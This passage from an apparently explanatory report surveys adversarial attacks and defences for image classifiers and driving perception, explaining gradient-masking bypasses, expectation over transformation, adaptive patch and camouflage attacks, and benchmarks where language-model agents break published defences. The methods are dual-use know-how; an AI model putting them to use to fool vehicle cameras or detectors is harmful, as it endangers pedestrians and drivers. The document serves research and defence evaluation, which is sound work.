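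Much of the gain came from training on more images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the best leaderboard entry trained on only these reaches 58.1% robust accuracy. The team that led in October 2020 trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs, which raised its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. This fits the theoretical result of Schmidt and colleagues that robust classifiers can need far more data than ordinary ones. Later teams generated their extra images with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators.

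Larger networks helped too. Three networks from 2021, each trained with 100 million synthetic images, scored 58.5% (PreActResNet-18), 63.4% (WideResNet-28-10) and 66.1% (WideResNet-70-16). The small PreActResNet-18 scored only slightly higher than the best larger network trained without added images, so a developer needs both a larger network and added images.

### The scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this route could lead. They trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

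L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on test images, a mixture of the clean and the attacked loss. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains no matter how large they get. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The formula shows how best to divide computation between N and D. With good synthetic images, the ideal values of both grow roughly as the square root of the computation, so a developer with four times the computation should roughly double both. By this rule, the network that held the previous record was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more computation,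 they then set the record of 73.7%.

The fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Matching people, whom the researchers also place near 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is almost a billion times as much computation as the record model used, which was somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The exact number is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the runs used to fit it, and a better training method would change the curve. The estimate is still convincing evidence that scaling up today's method will not solve the problem.

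The human figure comes from a small experiment in which three people and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images the record model got wrong. The people were right on about 64% of them. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 images the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%.

Many of the images that raters got wrong no longer showed the labelled object clearly. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid for this reason, and 39% of those led most raters to the same wrong answer as the network. So the 8/255 budget does not always preserve the true label, contrary to the benchmark's assumption, at least on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Without the invalid images, the record model scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%.

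All three human raters belonged to the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people. So the study supports the claim that 100% is the wrong target more strongly than the claim that people and ideal networks share a limit of 90%.

### Harder datasets and the cost in clean accuracy

The top RobustBench model on CIFAR-100 has a clean accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7% under the same perturbation budget as on CIFAR-10, although its developers added 50 million synthetic images to the training data.

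On ImageNet the budget is half as large, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong networks, all adversarially trained with three-step PGD and tested on the same 1,000 images:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
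| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

A sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points either way. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) quotes the leaderboard's own scores for the two largest networks, which are slightly lower, at 58.5% for ConvNeXt-L and 59.6% for Swin-L. The highest AutoAttack score Bunzel lists for ImageNet is 62.1%, for a Swin-L with the MeanSparse add-on. On CIFAR-10, a tailored attack lowered the score of a model with the same add-on from 75.3% to 73.1%.

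Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The loss is easy to miss because the CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points less accurate on them than the ordinary network in the first table, but that network is old, and the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where a published score existed for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, at the ℓ∞ budgets above. The average gaps to the best ordinary classifiers were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points, but some of those classifiers were trained on very large additional datasets. The averages also include many older models, and the ordinary scores come from papers with different training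 recipes.

By the earlier calculation for TRADES, which counted all errors equally, the CIFAR-10 leader makes fewer errors than the ordinary network in the table once attackers alter more than about 1.5% of the images. The threshold is about 7% against a classifier that gets 99.5% of clean images right and every attacked image wrong. Both thresholds are well below the 28% for TRADES, but far above any plausible share of altered signs on a road.

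### Attacks that the developers did not train for

Adversarial training protects a model much better against a new method of searching among the changes allowed in training than against a kind of change that training never included.

AutoAttack provides some evidence of this, since developers usually train with a few steps of PGD and two of AutoAttack's four attacks work quite differently. The Swin-L in the table scores only 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) adds evidence from black-box attacks, testing 13 of them on defended ImageNet models with the usual budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, changed the prediction on 87.4% of images for an undefended model and 2.2% for a model that other researchers had adversarially trained in 2020.

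Attackers can regain a little of the success they lose to adversarial training by building the attack on a substitute model that is also adversarially trained. With these robust substitutes, BASES, an attack that combines several substitutes with feedback from the target, succeeded against the most robust models on 12.6% of images, up from 1.3%. Across all attacks and targets, robust substitutes raised the success rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it means attackers can use the robust models that developers publish to improve their attacks.

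Adversarially trained networks have more trouble with kinds of change they were not trained on. Singh and colleagues' network lost more than two-thirds of its robust accuracy when the attack switched from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests of ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under all three norms, and likewise concludes that testing with several norms reveals failures that testing with one misses. RobustBench ranks models separately on natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, and uses average accuracy there because no attacker is choosing the worst case. It has no ranking for patches. A car developer therefore cannot infer from an ℓ∞ score how well a model will handle fog or stickers.

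In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested more visible changes by laying semi-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet pictures. They retrained three ResNet-50 networks on a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures. The retrained networks coped with patterns of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with an unfamiliar colour scheme. Six volunteers classified more than 93% of the pictures correctly even at the highest opacity. The researchers fixed their patterns in advance, whereas an attacker can search for the shapes and colours that work best and print them.

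A network that is robust to small changes may still separate classes differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two robust networks, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks in the ImageNet table each agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. An average near 50% follows from the design, because every human answer agrees with exactly one of the two networks. The comparison is more informative for 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

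### Scale without adversarial training

If size and data help this much, a developer might hope to use a very large model without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often a model misclassified a picture that it had classified correctly before the picture was changed. The six families of changes included random colour shifts, geometric patterns, natural corruptions and artistic renditions.

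Larger models failed less often. When each factor was considered separately, having ten times as many parameters was associated with a failure rate 13.4 percentage points lower, and having ten times as many training images with a rate 3.2 points lower. But large models usually have large training sets as well. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the reduction associated with ten times as many images shrank to 0.5 points, while the reduction for parameters was still 12.5 points.

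Data quality may matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the pictures, about half the rate that the trend predicts for a model of its size. Its developers trained it on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. The three models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection.

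None of the six families of changes involves searching for a particular model's weak points, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Their trends therefore describe resistance to unusual images more than resistance to an attacker. Model size has so far been a poor substitute for adversarial training against deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues transferred PGD images to six commercial vision-language models, with success rates between 22% and 100%.

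### Retraining detectors on camouflaged cars

All these benchmarks test classifiers, but driving software must also locate objects. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues attacked and then retrained systems that locate objects. These systems combine images from several cameras around the car into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a grid of features that represents the surroundings from above. Some use the map to place three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, and others use it to mark the areas vehicles occupy.

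This hiding attack covers an entire car with a printed pattern. Lyu and colleagues computed the pattern in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they could render each scene once with the camouflaged car and once with no car. They adjusted the pattern to make the two BEV maps as similar as possible around the car's position. The car affects only about 3% of the map, and when they compared whole maps instead, the attack had almost no effect.

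The camouflage lowered the average precision of BEVFormer-base, the detector it was designed against, from 0.618 to 0.191. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more of the vehicles and falls as it draws more false boxes. The camouflage worked best at 10 metres, the shortest distance tested. Blurring or compressing the camera images improved detection only a little or made it worse.

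They also stuck the printed pattern on a full-size Audi and photographed it with six cameras. BEVFormer-base missed the camouflaged car in 49.6% of the cases in which it had detected the same car in normal paint. The average was 51.2% for three detectors not used to design the pattern. This is still component-level success, since no car was using the detectors' output to drive.

As a defence, Lyu and colleagues retrained each model on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car, then tested it on the camouflage again with different camera configurations. The first five models in the table are detectors, scored by average precision. The other three mark occupied areas and are scored by the overlap between the marked and true areas.

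| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage, before retraining | Camouflage, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 |
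| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 |

After retraining on the camouflaged car, BEVFormer-base recovered almost all of its lost score, BEVFormer-small less than half, and BEVFormer-tiny about a quarter. Part of the improvement may have come from extra practice on simulated images rather than from exposure to the camouflage, since Lift-Splat-Shoot scored higher on the camouflaged car after retraining than it first had on the normal one. The models had originally learned from real photographs, and an earlier round of training on 500 ordinary simulated samples had doubled BEVFormer-base's score in the simulator, from 0.309 to 0.618. The researchers did not retrain a second copy of each model on 500 more samples of the car in normal paint, which would have separated the two effects. They also give no scores for normal paint after the retraining, so any loss on clean data is unknown.

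The models had also already seen the test attack, because the same camouflage appeared in training and testing. The pattern stayed fixed while the models learned, unlike in adversarial training proper. The experiment shows that a detector can learn to recognise a car under one known camouflage pattern. An attacker who knew about the retraining would compute another pattern against the retrained model, but Lyu and colleagues did not try this. The first pattern had taken only about 20 hours to compute on a single graphics processor.

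## Published defences tested again by attackers who know them

To re-evaluate a published defence, researchers study how it works, usually with its code, and design an attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness but had not proved it. Seven owed their scores to a disrupted gradient, and the researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partly.

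Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. But they still substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, most of which had already passed some adaptive test. They chose the thirteen to cover different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general, but they reported every defence they chose. A 2025 re-test of twelve defences for language models had the same result.

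A weak defence can score well in its developers' tests because it hides the gradient from the attack, or because the attack they used ignores a filter or pursues the wrong goal.

### Hidden gradients

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient towards higher loss. Some defences make the gradient unreliable without removing the adversarial examples, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

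Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros recording which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The developers tested it with a modified attack and reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training.

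Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed the network's output, but replaced each step with a gradual ramp when they computed the gradient. This method, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gives a gradient that is slightly wrong but good enough. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% with it. The network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had therefore made adversarial training worse, because the network was trained against an attack too weak to find the real adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in many of the combined defences they examined.

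The developers' own results contained a warning. A transfer attack had lowered accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% that remained after their white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Athalye and colleagues list further signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
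- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence masks the gradient by design. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest signals and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which signals it keeps, so the output jumps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. On RobustBench, a network of this type scores 18.50% under AutoAttack. Stronger attacks lowered that to 7.40%, mainly by running Square Attack, which needs no gradients, from 30 random starts. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the score of a different network with the same mechanism to 0.16%.

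The leaderboard also has milder cases. In the three below, developers added a component to an adversarially trained network and gained one to five points under AutoAttack.

| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the current leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
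| MeanSparse, on the 2023 leader | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

All three defences score lower under the strongest known attack than the original network does under AutoAttack. BPDA was enough to bring MeanSparse below that score. Against the Neural ODE model, the attackers computed adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the defended model.

### Filters and random changes

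Many defences clean the image before the network classifies it. If g is the filter and f the network, the attacker has to fool f(g(x)) rather than f(x). When g is smooth, ordinary gradients through both parts often suffice. When it is not, the attacker can exploit the fact that a useful filter changes a normal image very little, so that g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

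The attacker filters the image, computes the gradient for the filtered version and applies it to the unfiltered one. Each step is inexact, but the errors tend to average out over many steps.

One of the ICLR defences offered five filters for ImageNet pictures, including JPEG compression and a method that rebuilds each picture from pieces of clean ones. Its developers reported more than 60% accuracy with the best filter. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy with the strongest to 0%, and in every case made the network output a class they had picked in advance.

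Randomness complicates an attack, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. Another ICLR defence enlarged each picture by a random amount and padded it at random. Its developers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of draws, a method called expectation over transformation. This reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

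Newer filters have done no better. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the adversarial pattern too. *Auto-ART* describes how the method's robustness fell sharply once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this.

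### Attacks with the wrong goal

An attack with perfect gradients can also fail if its loss is a poor measure of success. Tramèr and colleagues found that several developers had tested their defences with such a loss, so even an optimiser that always found the maximum might not have produced an adversarial example.

Dummy-class defences score highly on AutoAttack because of this mistake. A classifier for K classes gets 2K outputs, one real and one dummy for each class. It learns to assign clean images to the real output for their class and attacked images to the dummy output for the same class. When the classifier is in use, a "dummy car" output counts as a car.

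Suppose an image of a car scores 5.0 for car, 4.8 for dummy car and 3.0 for truck. A standard attack is designed to push the car score below any other score. It meets that goal once the car score drops to 4.7, just below dummy car, but the system still reports a car. To fool the system, the attack must push both car scores below the truck score.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that lowers both. It adds a loss for the real output and a loss for the dummy output, with weights α and 1 − α:

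α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_real − z_dummy)))

Here z_real and z_dummy are the two scores, and c sets how sharply the attack concentrates on the higher one. At a moderate c the attack works on both scores at once, but at a very high c it switches abruptly between them and is less effective.

They tested three dummy-class defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best had a clean accuracy of 88.81% and an accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack, which used 4,900 steps. The new attack lowered the latter figure to 32.01% with 100 steps and 29.52% with 1,000. After three steps, it had already reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did. Accuracy for the other two defences fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. For comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Gonçalves and colleagues started from had 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without dummy classes.

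AutoAttack is therefore a reliable test only for models like those its designers had in mind. Yu and colleagues beat the defence by examining how it turns scores into predictions, without needing any new theory.

### Patch defences on object detectors

Patch attacks on object detectors are closer to the conditions on a road. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, including several versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 pictures. Each patch was universal, meaning that one pattern was computed to work on many pictures. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector but, in the main test, ignored the defence.

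Most of the experiments test attacks that hide pedestrians from the detector. The score is the average precision for people, on a scale from 0 to 100, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. Without a defence, the average score was 30.7. The table shows the nine defences that come without a proof. The lowest score is for the worst combination of detector and attack.

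| Defence | How it deals with the patch | Mean | Lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Finds regions unlike clean images, using a generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Segments the picture with a large general-purpose model and removes regions that do not belong | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32.1 s |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches with a trained detector | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Smooths areas where pixel values change sharply | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 s |
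| Adyolo | Detects patches with a trained detector | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Marks patch pixels with a trained segmentation network | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Looks for areas of high entropy, which are unusually disordered | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Looks for abnormally strong signals inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | Locates and repairs patches with a diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 s |

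All nine defences help on average. None is fast enough to process every frame from a camera that records 30 a second, which allows 0.033 seconds per frame. Better hardware could close the gap for SAC, Adyolo and NutNet. PAD is far slower, and a car at 30 mph covers about 430 metres in the time PAD needs for one image.

How accurately a defence located the patch was a poor predictor of how well it protected the pedestrian. NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which located them with only average accuracy. Zheng and colleagues therefore object to judging a defence by patch detection alone.

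Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, were harder to remove. Against one such method, GNAP, SAC made no difference and NutNet raised detection scores by 7 points, whereas NutNet raised them by 31 against T-SEA, which produces a conspicuous pattern. But GNAP also did less damage, so there was less to recover. Without a defence, the detectors averaged 73.5 against GNAP and 36.6 against T-SEA. Making a patch look natural weakens the attack, and whether that is worthwhile for the attacker depends on the defence. With NutNet in place, T-SEA was still more harmful than GNAP.

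Many researchers had attributed the difficulty of defending against natural-looking patches to high frequencies, the fine detail in a pattern. Zheng and colleagues found that these patches differed little from others in fine detail. They did differ in their overall statistics, measured by the distance between the features that a neural network extracts from each set. A defence that has learned what typical patches look like may not recognise them.

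For the physical test, the researchers printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from various angles and in five levels of light. As distance increased, the attacks weakened and detection scores rose from about 60 to 85. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of a frontal view, and better in brighter light. Most defences that had done well on digital images did well here too, but many others now did better than PAD, which found the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. In a car, that error would have the same effect as a successful hiding attack.

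Nine metres is also less than the 15 metres a car needs to stop from 30 mph under hard braking, so a first detection at the distances tested would come too late at that speed. At longer range, both the patch and the pedestrian occupy fewer pixels.

### Adaptive attacks on the patch defences

Zheng and colleagues then gave the attackers full knowledge of each defence. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD stayed largely unaffected.

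SAC uses a trained network to mark the patch, so an attacker can add that network's output to the objective and search for a patch that hides the person and that SAC does not mark. A similar change defeated LGS, since the attacker only has to reward smooth patches. NutNet was the best defence against fixed patches and DIFFender was one of the worst, but NutNet was the more vulnerable of the two when attackers adapted their patches to the defence.

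Zmask detects patches by the strong signals they produce inside the network, and Jedi detects them by their disorder. Removing these properties to evade detection also weakens the patch, which is why both defences held up relatively well against adaptive attacks. However, both did poorly against fixed patches, so adaptive attacks had less protection to remove.

PAD's resistance is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of the large segmentation model, which makes a patch hard to optimise by gradient. They explain DIFFender's result by the randomness of its diffusion model. Both explanations suggest that effective patches are hard to find, but neither gives a reason to think they don't exist. The ICLR defences failed in this way. Their developers mistook awkward or random computation for robustness until someone found a better gradient. Diffusion purification,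 a close relative of DIFFender, failed in the same way years later.

PAD's running time may also have protected it. PAD takes 32 seconds per image, so 1,000 attack steps on a single picture take about nine hours, and a universal patch requires many pictures. According to Athalye and colleagues, making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust. An attacker can wait for days or rent more machines. The running time also makes PAD too slow for a car, which cannot wait 32 seconds for each frame.

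Attacks that do not depend on PAD's gradients would test it more convincingly. An attacker could replace the segmentation model with a smoother substitute when computing the gradient, as with thermometer encoding, or use a search like Square Attack. PAD also sometimes removes people by mistake, so an attacker might find it easier to look for clothing that provokes this error than for a patch that PAD misses. Until such attacks have failed, PAD's resistance counts as untested. Even if they fail, PAD is too slow and made too many errors in the physical test to be used for driving.

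### Patch defences with a proof

The remaining two defences in the benchmark, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, which means their guarantees hold even against an attacker who knows how they work, as long as the patches stay within a stated number and size. ObjectSeeker blanks out parts of the picture along many horizontal and vertical lines and runs the detector on each version. If one version removes the whole patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find the object.

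Zheng and colleagues compared these two with the others under a single attack, T-SEA, within the limits that the proofs require. With YOLOv3 and one patch, the score was 32.2 without a defence, 68.5 with DetectorGuard, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. A second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's score by only 0.3 points and NutNet's by 3.4. But ObjectSeeker has to try combinations of patch positions, so its computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

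The certified defences score about 18 points lower on these figures, but the comparison uses a fixed attack, which favours the uncertified ones. NutNet's 87.4 was measured against one patch method that was not designed to evade it, and the score drops once the attacker adapts. A certificate guarantees a minimum score against every allowed patch, for the objects that the proof covers. However, the proof assumes one patch of a given size, and a vandal could use several stickers or a larger one.

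### Retraining on more patches

Three of the defences learn from examples of patches, so more examples might help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 60% of their images and tested them on the rest. They left two patch methods intended for clothing, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, out of the training set. The first pair of columns below shows averages for the five methods in the training set.

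| Defence | Familiar methods: before | after | AdvCloak: before | after | AdvTshirt: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 | 73.9 | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 67.6 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 | 85.6 | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

The average gain over all methods was 15.1 points, with 9.6 on familiar methods and 28.7 on the two that were left out, where the original defences had been much weaker. SAC's gain of 67 points on AdvCloak accounts for a good part of the 28.7-point average. Adyolo barely improved on the same patches.

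This is better evidence than Lyu and colleagues had for their retrained models, because some of the test patches came from methods not used to train the defences. It suggests that variety in the training set matters, since a defence trained on a narrow set of patches learns those patches rather than patches in general. Adyolo, for example, scored 8.2 on AdvTshirt even though its developers had used a form of adversarial training, alternately improving the patch and the model.

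However, the attackers computed the patches in this test against the detectors alone, before anyone retrained the defences, and did not change them afterwards. SAC's higher scores therefore do not show that it would now resist the adaptive attack that had easily bypassed it.

### What an attack now costs

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. If so, the shortage of people who can break a defence gives it some practical protection. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could break defences.

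One benchmark of defences for image classifiers began with a search of about 612,000 papers for defences with public code. Of 211 suitable papers, only 46 had code that could be made to run, and these yielded 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and must return altered images. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half the accuracy on the originals.

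The agent works in four steps. It gets the defence to run on an image, makes the computation differentiable, tries a one-step attack and extends that attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, it completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real-world defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, a final success rate of 21%. Of the 40 failures, 29 came in the first two steps, before the agent could compute a gradient. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version does not contain. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

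In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported a success rate of 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for their best combination of agents. That combination broke 87% of the course exercises. The project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Many of the 63% of defences left unbroken survived because of messy or outdated code, which would delay a human expert but not stop one, and Carlini and colleagues count over thirty published defences that people have already shown to be ineffective. A few of the unbroken ones may well be robust, since the set includes adversarially trained networks. Not every break is conclusive either, because the researchers may have run some defences with poor settings.

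The models in this test are well over a year old, and agents have become much better at handling unfamiliar code, so 37% is probably too low now. Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), their white-box attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks wrong, and a defence that relies on the attacker's lack of skill protects less each year.

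### What has survived

Adversarial training has held up best in these re-tests. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had reported, and found none of their warning signs in the defence. On RobustBench, no stronger attack has lowered the current leader's AutoAttack score. However, according to *Auto-ART*, the adversarial training method TRADES masks gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and robustness weight, which inflates its scores.

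Certified defences withstand later attacks because their robustness is proven, but they are less accurate. RobustBench lists a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is almost exact, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. A proof also depends on the software that checks it, and *Auto-ART* cites bugs found in three established verification programs.

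In their 2026 paper on vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues judge that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. They add that adversarial training scales poorly with model size.

A developer might reply that these tests represent a worst case, because hardly anyone who wants to deface a stop sign has the weights of the car's network, a description of its defences and the patience to optimise against both. For an attacker who prints a patch from the internet, the relevant scores are those for fixed attacks, and there NutNet more than doubles the average precision for pedestrians. Athalye and colleagues accept that a developer may keep some details secret, and they note that one of the filters they broke might be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

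The reply is reasonable for cars, whose software is closed, but some of the broken defences also fail against attackers who cannot see inside the network. Square Attack, which caused much of the drop in k-Winners-Take-All's accuracy, needs only the network's outputs. The Neural ODE model lost its advantage when tested on adversarial examples computed on another network, and thermometer encoding lost 13 points to a transfer attack in its developers' own tests. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a believable threat model should assume at least that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can send queries to the system. A car's owner can query it by showing it altered signs, though far more slowly than a program can query a network.

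How often attackers with such skills turn up is unknown. *Auto-ART* found no prospective field studies of adversarial incidents among the research it reviewed.

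## Physical attacks on cameras, LiDAR and sensor fusion

The attacks described so far mostly changed pixel values in image files. Researchers have also attacked cameras and LiDAR from outside the car, using stickers, lamps, lasers and specially shaped objects.

### Why a digital attack usually fails once printed

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first physical adversarial examples, in 2016. They printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints with a phone, and found that a classifier still got them wrong. The phone was close to the paper and pointed almost straight at it.

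A moving car makes conditions worse for an adversarial pattern printed on a sign. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the image and its angle changes, sun or shade shifts the colours, and motion blurs the edges. The camera also adjusts exposure and white balance and adds noise. The printer has already altered the pattern, because it cannot reproduce every colour exactly.

Distance alone can erase an adversarial pattern. If an attack raises one pixel by 8 brightness steps and lowers its neighbour by 8, in a checkerboard pattern, the changes average to zero at twice the distance, because each camera pixel then covers four of the original ones. A 4-by-4 block of pixels that are all 8 steps brighter shrinks to 2 by 2 but keeps its full strength. Nothing in PGD favours the block, because it optimises the attack for one image at one distance.

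### Expectation over transformation

The remedy is to include these changes in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did this with expectation over transformation, the averaging method that later broke randomised defences. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of size, shifts in brightness and camera noise. The goal is a single altered input x′ that works well on average:

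max_x′ ( E_t∼T [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_t∼T [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] )

P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class y* given the transformed input. The distance d measures how different the altered and original inputs look after the same transformation. λ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference.

At each step, the attacker averages the gradient over a new random sample of transformations. A finely detailed pattern that works at only one distance helps under few of these transformations, so the search favours patterns that work under most of them.

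A transformation can also be a computer rendering of a three-dimensional object. For a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a constant plus a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface texture, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class. Over 1,000 random transformations per photograph, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time. For 200 textures on virtual objects, it did so 83.4% of the time. They then added printing errors and lighting to the random transformations, 3D-printed two objects, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and recognised it in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and recognised it in 10.

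An attack that has to work under a wider range of transformations needs a larger change, which makes it easier to see. The attacker also has to guess which transformations to include in T, and a condition left out, such as heavy rain, may still make the pattern fail.

### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

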